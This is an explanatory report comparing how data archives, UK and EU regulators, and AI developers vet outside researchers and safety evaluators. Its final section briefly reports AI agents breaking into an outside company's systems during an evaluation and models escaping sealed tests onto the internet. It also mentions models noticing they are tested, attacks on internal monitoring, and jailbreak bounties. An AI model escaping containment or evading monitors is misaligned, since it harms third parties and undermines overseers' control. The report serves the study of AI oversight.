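The most persuasive of the three is that a finished passport would have saved less time than its designers hoped. The agreement for restricted data is between the University of Michigan and the researcher's institution, so a researcher's credential can't replace it. If the institution wants to change the wording, SOMAR warns that the review usually takes up to six weeks and sometimes three months, even for changes already accepted elsewhere. Ethics approval and the security plan also depend on the project or the place of work. A passport could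 replace the CV, the proof of employment and perhaps the quiz, which are among the quickest parts of an application to supply.

ICPSR could find out how much those parts matter without involving any other institution. If SOMAR and DSDR both accepted one verified record of a researcher's employer, degree and training, ICPSR could compare how long their staff took to approve applications with and without the record.

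## The United Kingdom's accredited researchers

The UK already has a system close to the one ICPSR planned. A public body vets each researcher once, and seven secure data services rely on the result. ICPSR had to persuade other archives to accept its credential, but an Act of Parliament makes the British one a condition of access. The geneticist was accredited this way when she applied to the ONS for antibody measurements. Her accreditation is also valid at the other six services, although she needs separate approval for each project.

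### What the law requires

The *Digital Economy Act 2017* allows public authorities to release data they hold for research. For information about particular people or companies, section 64, in *Part 5 Digital government*, sets six conditions:

1. Someone first processes the data so that they name nobody and are not reasonably likely to reveal who anyone is.
2. Everyone who does this processing takes reasonable steps to prevent the release of identities, whether accidental or deliberate.
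3. The authority that holds the data, or one of the processors, makes the disclosure.
4. The research project has accreditation.
5. The processors and the researchers have accreditation.
6. Those who process or disclose the data have regard to a code of practice.

The UK Statistics Authority is responsible for all three kinds of accreditation and set up a Research Accreditation Panel to oversee them. Parliament approved the code and the accreditation criteria in July 2018, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*.

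The Act permits disclosure but does not require it, so a data owner can still refuse a project. Section 65 removes one legal reason to refuse, because a disclosure under the Act does not breach any duty of confidence that the owner owes. Data protection law still applies.

An older law, the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, covers unpublished ONS data. Researchers who use this data go through the same vetting, and the same panel has overseen both routes since September 2021.

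### How a researcher qualifies

The ONS handles applications. According to the ONS, a researcher takes these steps:

1. She opens an account with her work email address and switches on two-step verification. The ONS aims to answer account requests within five working days.
2. She asks the ONS to check her qualifications. She needs a degree with a substantial proportion of maths or statistics, at lower second-class (2:2) or above, or at least three years of quantitative research experience.
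3. She takes the free Safe Researcher Training course and passes a test. The course covers data security, the Five Safes and disclosure control, which means keeping published results from revealing anything about an individual.
4. She accepts a declaration that commits her to protecting the data's confidentiality.
5. The UK Statistics Authority adds her to a public register, unless she gives it a reason to leave her out.

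She can take the course elsewhere and send the ONS evidence that she passed. The UK LLC, a service that links long-running population studies, lists the UK Data Service and the Scottish Centre for Administrative Data Research (SCADR) as other providers. The whole process takes around three to five weeks, according to Research Data Scotland's *Accredited researcher status introduced for research access service applications*.

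Full accreditation lasts five years. To renew it, the researcher has her qualifications or experience checked again and retakes the test. ELIXIR's status lasts only twelve months, but it depends on a university post that the researcher might leave. A British researcher keeps her degree and training when she changes jobs, so a longer term is reasonable.

People who don't yet qualify for full accreditation can get provisional accreditation for three years. They need a fully accredited supervisor from the same organisation, who oversees all their projects and accepts responsibility if they breach the declaration. The supervisor is therefore more clearly liable than a researcher who vouches for a colleague at ELIXIR.

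These conditions mostly test whether someone can analyse data and knows the rules. They do little to test honesty, for which the scheme relies on the researcher's own declaration and the threat of losing access, or of prosecution for unlawfully disclosing personal information. But they avoid the "good professor" assumption, because a professor has to pass the same test as a junior analyst.

### Revised criteria and withdrawal

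The UK Statistics Authority started reviewing the criteria in 2025 and collected views through a survey and focus groups. It planned to consult formally in spring 2026, but its consultation, *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), opened on 31 July. The consultation page gives 23 October 2026 as the closing date, though the Royal Statistical Society's *Upcoming policy consultations* lists 31 December 2027. The proposals would loosen the entry requirements somewhat.

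| | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Substantial maths or statistics, at 2:2 or above | Relevant training in analysis or research methods, including mixed methods |
| Experience instead of a degree | Three years of quantitative research | Two years of applied research |
| Training | Safe Researcher Training and a test | Training in safe data handling and disclosure control, with more during the accreditation if required |
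| Length of full accreditation | Five years | Five years by default |

If the Authority adopts these rules, they will apply at all seven services. An archive that uses GA4GH passports can reject an issuer whose standards fall, but a British service has no equivalent choice about researchers. Data owners can still refuse individual projects.

The draft also lists reasons the UK Statistics Authority could suspend or withdraw a researcher's accreditation, including dishonesty in the application, breaking a data access agreement, failing the required training, and negligently letting someone without accreditation access identifiable data. The researcher could appeal to the Authority and apply again later.

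Under the draft, the Authority could also share suspended researchers' details with the accredited services. Tyler's interviewee described German research centres doing something similar by email. A formal process with published grounds and a right of appeal should be fairer to the researcher, but the body that made the decision would also hear the appeal.

### What the public registers reveal

The UK Statistics Authority publishes one register of accredited researchers and another of accredited projects. In mid-2026, the researcher register was current to 7 July and the project register to 1 June. According to the Authority's *Public Registers*, each project's entry lists its researchers, the protected data they use, the service where they work and the date of accreditation.

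The project register therefore already provides part of the history that ICPSR wanted to put on its passport. Any archive in the world can look up which British datasets a researcher has been allowed to use, but the listed details don't show whether she handled them properly.

The register could also help a rival publish first, a risk that Mhaidli and colleagues raised about ICPSR's passport. The UK accepts that risk so that the public can see who uses government data and for what.

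By 31 July 2026 the Authority had counted more than 6,400 accredited researchers and nearly 1,300 accredited projects. Many of those researchers may not be using their status. The ONS estimated in an earlier message to users, *The future of the Secure Research Service*, that around 6,000 accredited researchers could use its service and that about 1,500 were working on projects at any time.

### The services that rely on it

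The UK Statistics Authority lists twelve accredited data processors. Five only prepare data, for example by linking records and removing names. The other seven give researchers access, and some of them also prepare data. The dates below come from the Authority's *Digital Economy Act Accredited Processing Environments*.

| Service that gives access | First accredited | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| ONS Secure Research Service | May 2019 | June 2029 |
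| Northern Ireland Statistics and Research Agency, Research Support Unit | May 2019 | June 2029 |
| SAIL Databank | January 2020 | September 2030 |
| UK Data Archive | March 2020 | March 2030 |
| Electronic Data Research and Innovation Service (Scotland) | December 2020 | December 2026 |
| UK LLC | March 2023 | March 2028 |
| Health Informatics Centre, University of Dundee | March 2026 | March 2031 |

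Assessors compare each service's security with the controls in ISO 27001, an international standard, and visit the site. They also review most services between full assessments. In September 2025 the panel agreed to accredit the Dundee centre only once it had controls to monitor where users logged in from, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 22 September 2025* (2025). Its accreditation began six months later.

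A researcher's accreditation can outlast the platform they work on. ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025) reports that by July 2025 the ONS had stopped taking applications for external research on its newer platform, the Integrated Data Service. The platform has since lost its accreditation, but its users are accredited separately, so they can apply to work elsewhere without qualifying again.

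### Moving from one service to another

Suppose the geneticist finishes her antibody study in the ONS's Secure Research Service. She now wants to know whether infection affected people's earnings, and the UK Data Archive holds a suitable survey.

If her accreditation is still in date, she doesn't have to prove her degree, take the course or sign the declaration again, because the Archive can find her in the register.

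Her permission to use the ONS's data does not cover the new study. She has to send a project application to the Archive, which submits it to the Research Accreditation Panel. Three members, at least one independent of government, consider whether the project is lawful, ethical, transparent and in the public interest. They also consider whether the data suit the question and whether everyone on the team is accredited. The survey's owner also has to agree.

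She also has to arrange where she can work. To use the ONS service from home or her office, she needed her university to have a connectivity agreement with the ONS. Some datasets can be used only in a safe room, and the most restrictive dataset in a project determines where she can work on the whole project. She can't infer from the ONS agreement or its limits what the Archive will allow.

She may not be able to take all her earlier work with her. The ONS lets researchers take out tables, charts, reports and code after staff have checked them, but it does not let them take out machine learning model files. If she had trained a model on the antibody data, she would have to leave it behind.

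Accreditation may therefore save a researcher less time than it seems to. The ONS says that project applications take about ten weeks, or longer if a data owner's own boards have to approve them, and it lets people apply for accreditation at the same time. If a new applicant can become accredited in five weeks while her project waits ten, accreditation adds nothing to her total wait. Someone already accredited would then avoid a course, a test and some paperwork, but may not get access any sooner.

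Accreditation should save more time when someone joins a project that already has approval. The ONS tells project coordinators to report changes to the team before they happen, but to seek approval before changing a project's purpose or timescale. Adding an accredited colleague therefore seems to require notification rather than a fresh review. Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, needed a fresh approval from each regulator.

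### One form for several services

Services have asked for project details in different ways. Research Data Scotland's *RDS strengthens public involvement for research access* says that questions can differ between UK nations just enough to make applicants rewrite their answers.

A working group of the Authority and ADR UK, a partnership that promotes research with government data, has written a standard form to replace them. All the services in the group committed to trying it. As of December 2025, the pilot was due to end in March 2026. The same bodies would still make every decision, but the form should spare the geneticist some rewriting when she moves from the ONS to the Archive, if both adopt it.

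Since 30 October 2025, Research Data Scotland has required accredited researcher status for one of its application routes, instead of the training documents that researchers used to supply. The change does not affect applications to Scotland's health data panel.

### Why health data are mostly outside the scheme

Section 65 of the Act excludes information that public authorities hold in connection with health services or adult social care. The power therefore largely doesn't cover NHS records, which Taylor and colleagues' team needed for its studies. A researcher can combine such records with tax data, for example, in an accredited project, but she may also need approval from the bodies that govern the health data.

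The government plans to extend part of the scheme to the NHS, whose secure data environments let researchers analyse health records without downloading them. The health department, NHS England and the Authority want to assess these environments against the existing framework, with some health requirements added. The Research Accreditation Panel would advise, and the Secretary of State for Health would award the accreditation. The Authority would prefer a single accreditation that covered both kinds of service.

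But the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025) record that the plan covers only environments, not researchers or projects. A hospital data service could therefore meet the same security standard as the ONS and still vet the geneticist from scratch. The panel supported the plan, but nobody had yet decided how many environments it would include.

Health Data Research UK, a national institute for research with health data, has worked on a shared registry of approved people, which could help fill this gap. In September 2025 the panel asked the Authority to find out how the institute's work was progressing, although the panel was discussing the application form at the time. The minutes from September and December mention no arrangement for health data holders to accept the statistical accreditation, or for the Authority to accept an entry in a health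 registry.

Section 65 leaves health bodies free to disclose data under other powers, and nothing in it would stop them from asking researchers for accredited status, as Research Data Scotland does.

### Why the services accept it

The law is probably the main reason services accept the accreditation. Under section 64, an accredited service can't release personal information to an unaccredited researcher, even one its staff know well. It also has little reason to repeat the Authority's checks, because it will not have to defend the standard used in them. The accreditation is recognised at every service the Act covers, but mostly not elsewhere.

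A data body may also adopt the status by choice, as Research Data Scotland did. By then the law had already established the status, and the ONS was running the course and processing the applications. Research Data Scotland could use the credential without paying to build one, so its decision was easier than the one ICPSR asked other archives to make.

Shared training is less useful without shared approval. SCADR's *ONS Safe Researcher Training (ONS-SRT)* says that the same course counts towards a separate approved status for SLS, a Scottish data service. A researcher who wants both statuses doesn't have to take a second course, but she still needs a second approval.

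The small number of services cannot be the whole explanation either, because SOMAR and DSDR belong to the same institution and still collect much of the same information separately. But with only seven services, the Authority can inspect each one, which makes it safer to trust the people who use them. A misjudged researcher can also do less harm because the data stay on the service's machines.

The data owners also have a say in the standard. The Research Accreditation Panel's members include officials from the tax authority, the Department for Work and Pensions, and the Scottish and Welsh governments. If one of these bodies thinks the vetting is too weak, it can press for a stricter rule at every service, so it has less need to add its own check.

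## Vetted researchers under the EU Digital Services Act

The European Union gives the largest online companies much less choice than British data owners have about who uses their data. Under Article 40 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a national regulator vets the researcher, and the company must then give her the data the regulator specifies. But the approval covers one project and one platform, so she has to apply again for another project or platform.

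The law covers online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission had designated 28 of them by the end of August 2026, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it can search the web. Article 40 gives access to data about these services but does not require them to let outsiders test an AI model.

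Researchers who want data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts, apply to the company, which vets them itself. A regulator vets those who want data that the company doesn't publish, such as what its software recommended to each user. This second route opened at the end of October 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out its procedures.

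### From application to data

Suppose a political scientist in Amsterdam wants to know whether TikTok's recommendations spread false claims about elections. Each EU country has a regulator for the Act, and the decision belongs to the one where the platform has its main EU establishment. For TikTok, and for most of the other large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The application goes through five steps:

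1. She opens an account on the Commission's data access portal and applies on behalf of everyone who will use the data. She can send the application to the Dutch regulator or straight to the Irish one.
2. If she chooses the Dutch regulator, it makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. The Irish regulator encourages this route because it expects many applications, but it makes the final assessment itself.
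3. Within 80 working days of her application, the Irish regulator either sends TikTok a "reasoned request" for the data or tells her why it cannot. It can take longer if it gives her the reasons and a new date.
4. The request states when access begins and ends, and how TikTok must provide it. TikTok might have to send her files, or let her analyse the data in a secure environment that it or another company runs. The regulator publishes an overview of the request on the portal.
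5. TikTok has 15 days to ask for changes. Otherwise it must give access by the date in the request, along with any documents she needs to understand the data.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide for applicants, lists seven conditions that every researcher on an application must meet. The delegated regulation gives examples of supporting evidence.

| Condition | Evidence | Could the same evidence serve for a second project? |
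|---|---|---|
| Affiliation to a research organisation | An employment contract, for example | Yes, if she has not changed jobs |
| Independence from commercial interests | A declaration about this project | No |
| Disclosure of funding | The funder, the amount, and the nature and duration of the funding | No, unless the same grant pays for both |
| Data security and privacy | The risks and the planned safeguards | Partly, if the data and safeguards are similar |
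| Necessity and proportionality | Reasons for needing these data for this period | No |
| Purpose | A plan to study systemic risks in the EU, or measures against them | No |
| Free publication of the results | A commitment from each researcher | No |

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or children, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Studies of anything other than systemic risks do not qualify.

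The affiliation rule excludes independent researchers, but a civil society organisation can count as a research organisation if it conducts scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. Researchers outside the EU can also qualify, because the geographical limit applies to the risks they study. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* confirms that their location does not matter in principle.

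### A status tied to one project

In law, "vetted researcher" status belongs to a person and a project together, though the term suggests that it belongs to a person, as British accreditation does. The delegated regulation defines an application as a request for the status "for a specific research project involving access to data from a data provider". Irish law, in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), likewise lets the regulator designate someone only for the research in her application.

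The political scientist would therefore need a new application in each of these cases:

- She wants data from a second platform for the same project.
- She wants to use the TikTok data for a different project.
- A new colleague joins and needs access.
- She needs the data for longer than the request allows.

She also can't share the data with a journal's reviewers, who may want to check her results. The rule on new colleagues is stricter than the UK's.

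Two regulators considering the same project do not have to accept each other's assessments. Suppose a researcher wants to compare TikTok with Reddit, whose additional duties under the Act begin in January 2027. The Dutch regulator supervises Reddit, so it would decide on access to Reddit's data, but it could give only a preliminary view on TikTok, which another regulator supervises. The two regulators could disagree about whether she is independent, even though the project and funding are the same. The Commission encourages regulators to develop common criteria, which would make such disagreements less likely.

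Her earlier vetting might still help informally. She could reuse much of the text from one application in another, and a regulator might find an earlier approval persuasive. The delegated regulation also requires regulators to consider any training in data security when they decide how a platform should provide access. A British applicant could therefore mention the course she took for her accreditation, which might get her easier conditions but would not replace any part of the application.

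The company does have to accept the regulator's decision to grant the status. It can contest parts of the request, but it cannot vet the researcher again. The Commission enforces this duty. If the researcher later stops meeting the conditions, the Irish regulator can end her access, according to the law firm Matheson's note *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*.

### What a platform can contest

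While the Commission was drafting the procedure, platforms argued that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them negligently, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Bruns (2026) wrote up the talk live in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Weller noted that the same platforms regularly sell such data. That makes their objection less convincing, though the data they sell may not include the kind of internal data that Article 40 can cover.

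The Act lets a platform seek changes to a request on two grounds. The first is that the platform does not have access to the data, perhaps because the data do not exist or because encryption prevents access. The regulator then considers whether the platform has proved this and whether the lack of access is permanent.

The second ground is that access would seriously weaken the security of the service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The regulator weighs how likely and how severe the harm would be, and how far the conditions in the request already prevent it. According to the delegated regulation, commercial considerations should not lead automatically to refusal. They are a reason to change how the researcher gets the data, for instance by moving her work into a secure environment with individual logins and a record of each user's activity.

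The regulator deals with user privacy earlier, when it assesses the application, and neither ground names it. Researchers who want personal data must state their legal basis for using it and show that they have assessed the risks. The regulator can also consult the data protection authorities. A platform can't easily argue that privacy law forbids sharing the data, because a reasoned request creates a legal obligation that privacy law recognises as a basis for sharing. The platform also can't add its own privacy conditions.

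If the platform disagrees with the regulator's decision on the changes it requested, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which the platform pays for. The regulator can decline. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days from the platform's request to appoint a mediator and begin, and then at most 40 working days to settle. If they fail to agree, the regulator's decision stands. A dispute could therefore add up to 65 working days, or about three months, to the researcher's wait.

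A platform can also go to court. Matheson advises that a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to appeal under Irish law as soon as it receives the request, because the time limits are tight. No platform could bring such an appeal until the Irish regulator issued its first request.

### When the company does the vetting

The route for public data shows why the law might take vetting away from companies. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for making it too hard for researchers to get public data. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7 per cent of researchers' requests, according to *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026).

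Marsh and Seiling point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026) that X offered researchers the same access that anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month. The Commission also found that X had repeatedly confused the rules for public data with the rules for non-public data, which place extra requirements on researchers.

Researchers can sue for access to public data, but suing is a slow way to get data about an election. Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, first sued X for data about elections in Germany and lost because the court thought it had waited too long to sue. It won its second case on 17 February 2026, when a Berlin court ordered X to give it access until 30 June, with no limit on the amount of data, so that it could study risks to the Hungarian elections. The ruling also confirmed that researchers can sue in their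 own country's courts.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promises to make access free, shorten its vetting and avoid unnecessary questions. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, doubts that these promises will last. He cites a tracker to which researchers send their correspondence with platforms. None of the tracked applications to X led to direct access, and some applicants received repeated rounds of apparently prewritten questions. People with complaints are probably more likely to contribute to a tracker, but X's acceptance rate in the Commission's decision also suggests that X rarely grants access.

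### The first year of applications

Regulators have not yet produced better results for non-public data. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that they had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data. The Commission described all of them as under assessment, although the Irish regulator had already refused at least one in February.

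The Irish regulator had not yet sent any platform a reasoned request as of June, according to Matheson's note. In her talk on 16 September, Weller said that no regulator had approved an application for non-public data. By then, more than 80 working days had passed since the Commission's count, so all 49 applicants should have received a decision or a notice of delay. Many were probably still waiting for a decision, because Weller said that applications go through several rounds of discussion before regulators consider approving them.

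DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), the applicants' own account, describes the best-documented refusal. They applied for TikTok data through the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Two of them had taken part in a pilot where the procedure was discussed in detail. The Irish regulator refused them on 19 February 2026, after around 80 working days, because they had failed on five of seven points. Among other things, they had not proved vetted researcher status, said enough about their independence from commercial interests, or shown that they met the security and confidentiality requirements.

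This is one side of one case, and the application may have been weak. But the finding on independence suggests that applicants cannot easily tell how much evidence is enough. The delegated regulation lists a declaration as an example of proof of independence, while the Irish regulator warns in its guide that disclosing commercial interests is not enough. Anyone who applied on the first day also had no published approvals to learn from.

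### The work of applying

Weller says applicants need, among other things, a data management plan, a data protection impact assessment and compliance with the ISO 27001 security standard. A large university may have staff who can help with these, but a small charity may not, even if it qualifies as a research organisation. GESIS and several other organisations now offer applicants advice.

Funding can also be a problem, because a researcher may need a grant to prepare an application and analyse the data, while a funder may hesitate to pay for a study that might never get access to the data. The delegated regulation partly addresses this by letting applicants list funding that a funder is still considering.

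Applicants also have to describe data they have never seen. The law requires them to show that each request is necessary and proportionate, but *Puppets or partners?* (2026) raises the objection that they may not know enough to specify exactly what they need. Platforms must publish data catalogues to help, and researchers can ask for data the catalogues leave out. But Weller called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial.

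These burdens may explain why there were only 49 applications. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, 116 researchers answered a survey about Article 40 in spring 2025. Matheson reads the survey evidence as a sign of strong interest. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because one application can cover a whole team. Some researchers may also not know about the scheme. As late as October 2026, Hunsky (2026) announced in *AKOS* that Slovenia's regulator would introduce it to researchers at an event on 2 December.

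A portable credential would save researchers little of this work. It could prove where a researcher is employed, and perhaps that she has had security training. The refused team would still have had to explain how it was independent for that project and how it would protect TikTok's data. A single application for several platforms would probably save more work, since a researcher comparing three platforms now has to prove the same affiliation, funding and purpose three times.

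## How AI evaluators are vetted today

AI developers mostly decide for themselves which outsiders may test their models. No regulator decides for them, in the way that Ireland's regulator decides which researchers may use TikTok's restricted data. In late 2026 outsiders had two main ways to get more than ordinary access. They could join a trusted access programme, through which a developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public. Or their organisation could agree with the developer to assess its models, sometimes from inside its offices. The trusted access programmes are mainly for customers who want to use a model, so they are poorly suited to people who want to test one.

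### Access to cyber capabilities

A model that can find and exploit flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore restrict what ordinary accounts can do in cybersecurity and relax some of these restrictions for users they have vetted.

Individuals applying to OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, must pass an identity check that includes a government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which ties the login to a physical device. Members who don't set one up go back to ordinary access. The passkey reduces the risk that an approved account will be stolen or lent, one of the dangers Mhaidli and colleagues saw in ICPSR's passport.

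Organisations apply separately. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work it wants to do and the account it will use. OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That last factor is unrelated to whether the applicant is safe, so a small evaluator could be trustworthy and still look less useful than a company that protects hospitals.

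Organisations can request OpenAI's most capable models for dual-use work (work that could serve attack or defence) through a scheme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* requires additional identification, a professional use case, and a statement of whether the applicant is a government entity or works on behalf of one. Participants accept terms that form part of their services agreement with OpenAI, so approval is tied to a contract. A personal credential couldn't replace that contract, just as it couldn't replace ICPSR's agreements for restricted data.

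An applicant's location may matter too. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI is tightening its restrictions on high-risk entities and jurisdictions. A good record wouldn't help someone who falls under such a rule, as with NIH's ban on institutions in certain countries.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. According to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an organisation applies once, and its administrators then decide which colleagues get a place. The application includes details of the organisation and the person applying, a description of their security work, and a statement that the organisation has the security controls its tier requires. Anthropic therefore relies on the organisation to choose the users, somewhat as ELIXIR relies on a university to say who is faculty.

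The programme has two levels, Defense Access and Red Team Access. Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Independent researchers can apply as individuals, but only for Defense Access, however good their record.

By default, approval covers security work on the organisation's own code. External use needs a separate application, so a firm that tests other people's systems would presumably have to apply twice. Anthropic also keeps data from everyone enrolled, with some exceptions, to watch for misuse. This is closer to All of Us, which authorises researchers and then monitors what they do, than to NIH's committees.

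Anthropic separates high-risk dual-use activities, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, from activities it considers almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. The programme can approve users for the dual-use activities but not for the malicious ones. That is sensible for customers, since a defender rarely needs new ransomware, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to know whether the model could write it.

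Approval can be quick. In one case described in AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher in the morning and the company approved them within three hours. The newsletter infers that Anthropic looks for public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published findings, conference talks or a security firm with customers. If that inference is right, Anthropic makes its own version of the "good professor" assumption by relying on public reputation instead of evidence of how someone handles dangerous tools.

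Users may still have requests blocked after they are approved. Fintable (2026) reproduces what appears to be an email from Anthropic's safeguards team to a user in this position. The email advises checking that the approval is attached to the correct organisation ID, and then reporting the block as a possible false positive. Its authenticity is unconfirmed, but it is consistent with the programme's rules, under which approval covers users only when they use the organisation's account.

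### Access for biology

OpenAI has several routes for biologists, and all of them approve organisations.

- OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers vetted organisations its mainline models for legitimate work in biology. They have to describe themselves and their proposed uses.
- GPT-Rosalind is a separate model for the life sciences, which OpenAI makes available to eligible institutions as a research preview. OpenAI's *Request access* lists legitimate scientific research among the criteria.
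- OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives select institutions a less restricted version of its services. They must already have a service agreement with OpenAI, which also considers their biosafety and security controls.

When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026, it reserved access for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and maintain strong security and governance, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The geneticist from the earlier examples would probably meet the research criterion easily. But her university would still have to apply, and her accreditation from the UK Statistics Authority would at best support a small part of its application.

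An evaluator might find the research criterion harder to meet. Someone who wants to measure whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen isn't developing a treatment, and she needs the model to answer the questions its safeguards are meant to block. OpenAI may well make exceptions for such people, but those would fall outside the programmes' stated purpose.

Anthropic has used a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding faults, to test its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Testers looked for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model past its safeguards on a wide range of questions. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited back researchers from an earlier bounty, so their record carried over, but only from one Anthropic program to another. Others could apply if they had experience of red teaming or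 had shown they could find jailbreaks.

### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

Access programmes give outsiders a model, perhaps with fewer restrictions. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive or undermine their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is no longer enough, for three reasons. Some severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before anyone outside can test it. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret.

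Apollo Research stands to benefit from this conclusion, since it wants to be an embedded evaluator. But the argument gained some support in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research points out that the problem arose much earlier in development than the final model, which is the version outsiders have usually tested.

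A company has to trust an evaluator working inside it much more than a customer with fewer restrictions. She may see source code, training data and unpublished test results. The company has to worry about leaks to competitors and what she will say in public, as well as misuse.

An evaluator's approval can also stop being useful when circumstances change. In July 2026, Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. The same month, it disclosed that Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed tests, reached the open internet and entered the real systems of outside organisations. During the halt, even evaluators who had done nothing wrong could not use their approval for those tests.

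### The September 2026 commitments

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to stronger assessment by independent outsiders, who would be embedded in the company with employee-like access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company that day. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

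Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month. Under this voluntary agreement, they promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but they still chose which ones got access.

The negotiations that followed were mostly about information. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, says both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But a company's most valuable secrets can also be relevant to how risky its models are. Anthropic reportedly became more open as the talks went on.

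### Whom Anthropic chose

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. According to CNA, the team has six people. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

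Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in assessing frontier models, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. They also need to be independent, so they shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic itself applies these criteria when choosing an evaluator.

METR also had a record with Anthropic, which a new applicant would lack. It had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Earlier in 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. Tyler found that archives come to rely more on a researcher's record than on her qualifications, and Anthropic may have reasoned the same way. METR has also published its general approach to protecting confidential information,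 so other developers can at least read how it says it handles such information.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for its evaluators, which CNA describes.

| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish | Evaluator named at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow subject | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly | None |
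| Third | Roughly what an employee could see | Much the same as at the second level | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review. An evaluator could therefore earn a higher level of access by doing good work at a lower one. This resembles the security levels on ICPSR's planned passport, except that the evaluator's record would count only at Anthropic.

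The third evaluator, Accenture, has business ties to Anthropic that raise a question about its independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting company its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025.

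A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, as Anthropic could argue, but it seems to fail the evaluators' test even if it passes Anthropic's. Another developer that agreed with the evaluators couldn't rely on Anthropic's judgement that Accenture is independent, and would have to examine the relationship itself.

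### Whom OpenAI chose

On 16 November, OpenAI named the research labs Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

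| Assessor | What it will examine | People and duration | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Unclear | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
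| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | Unclear | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December | It can't publish results about internal-only models |

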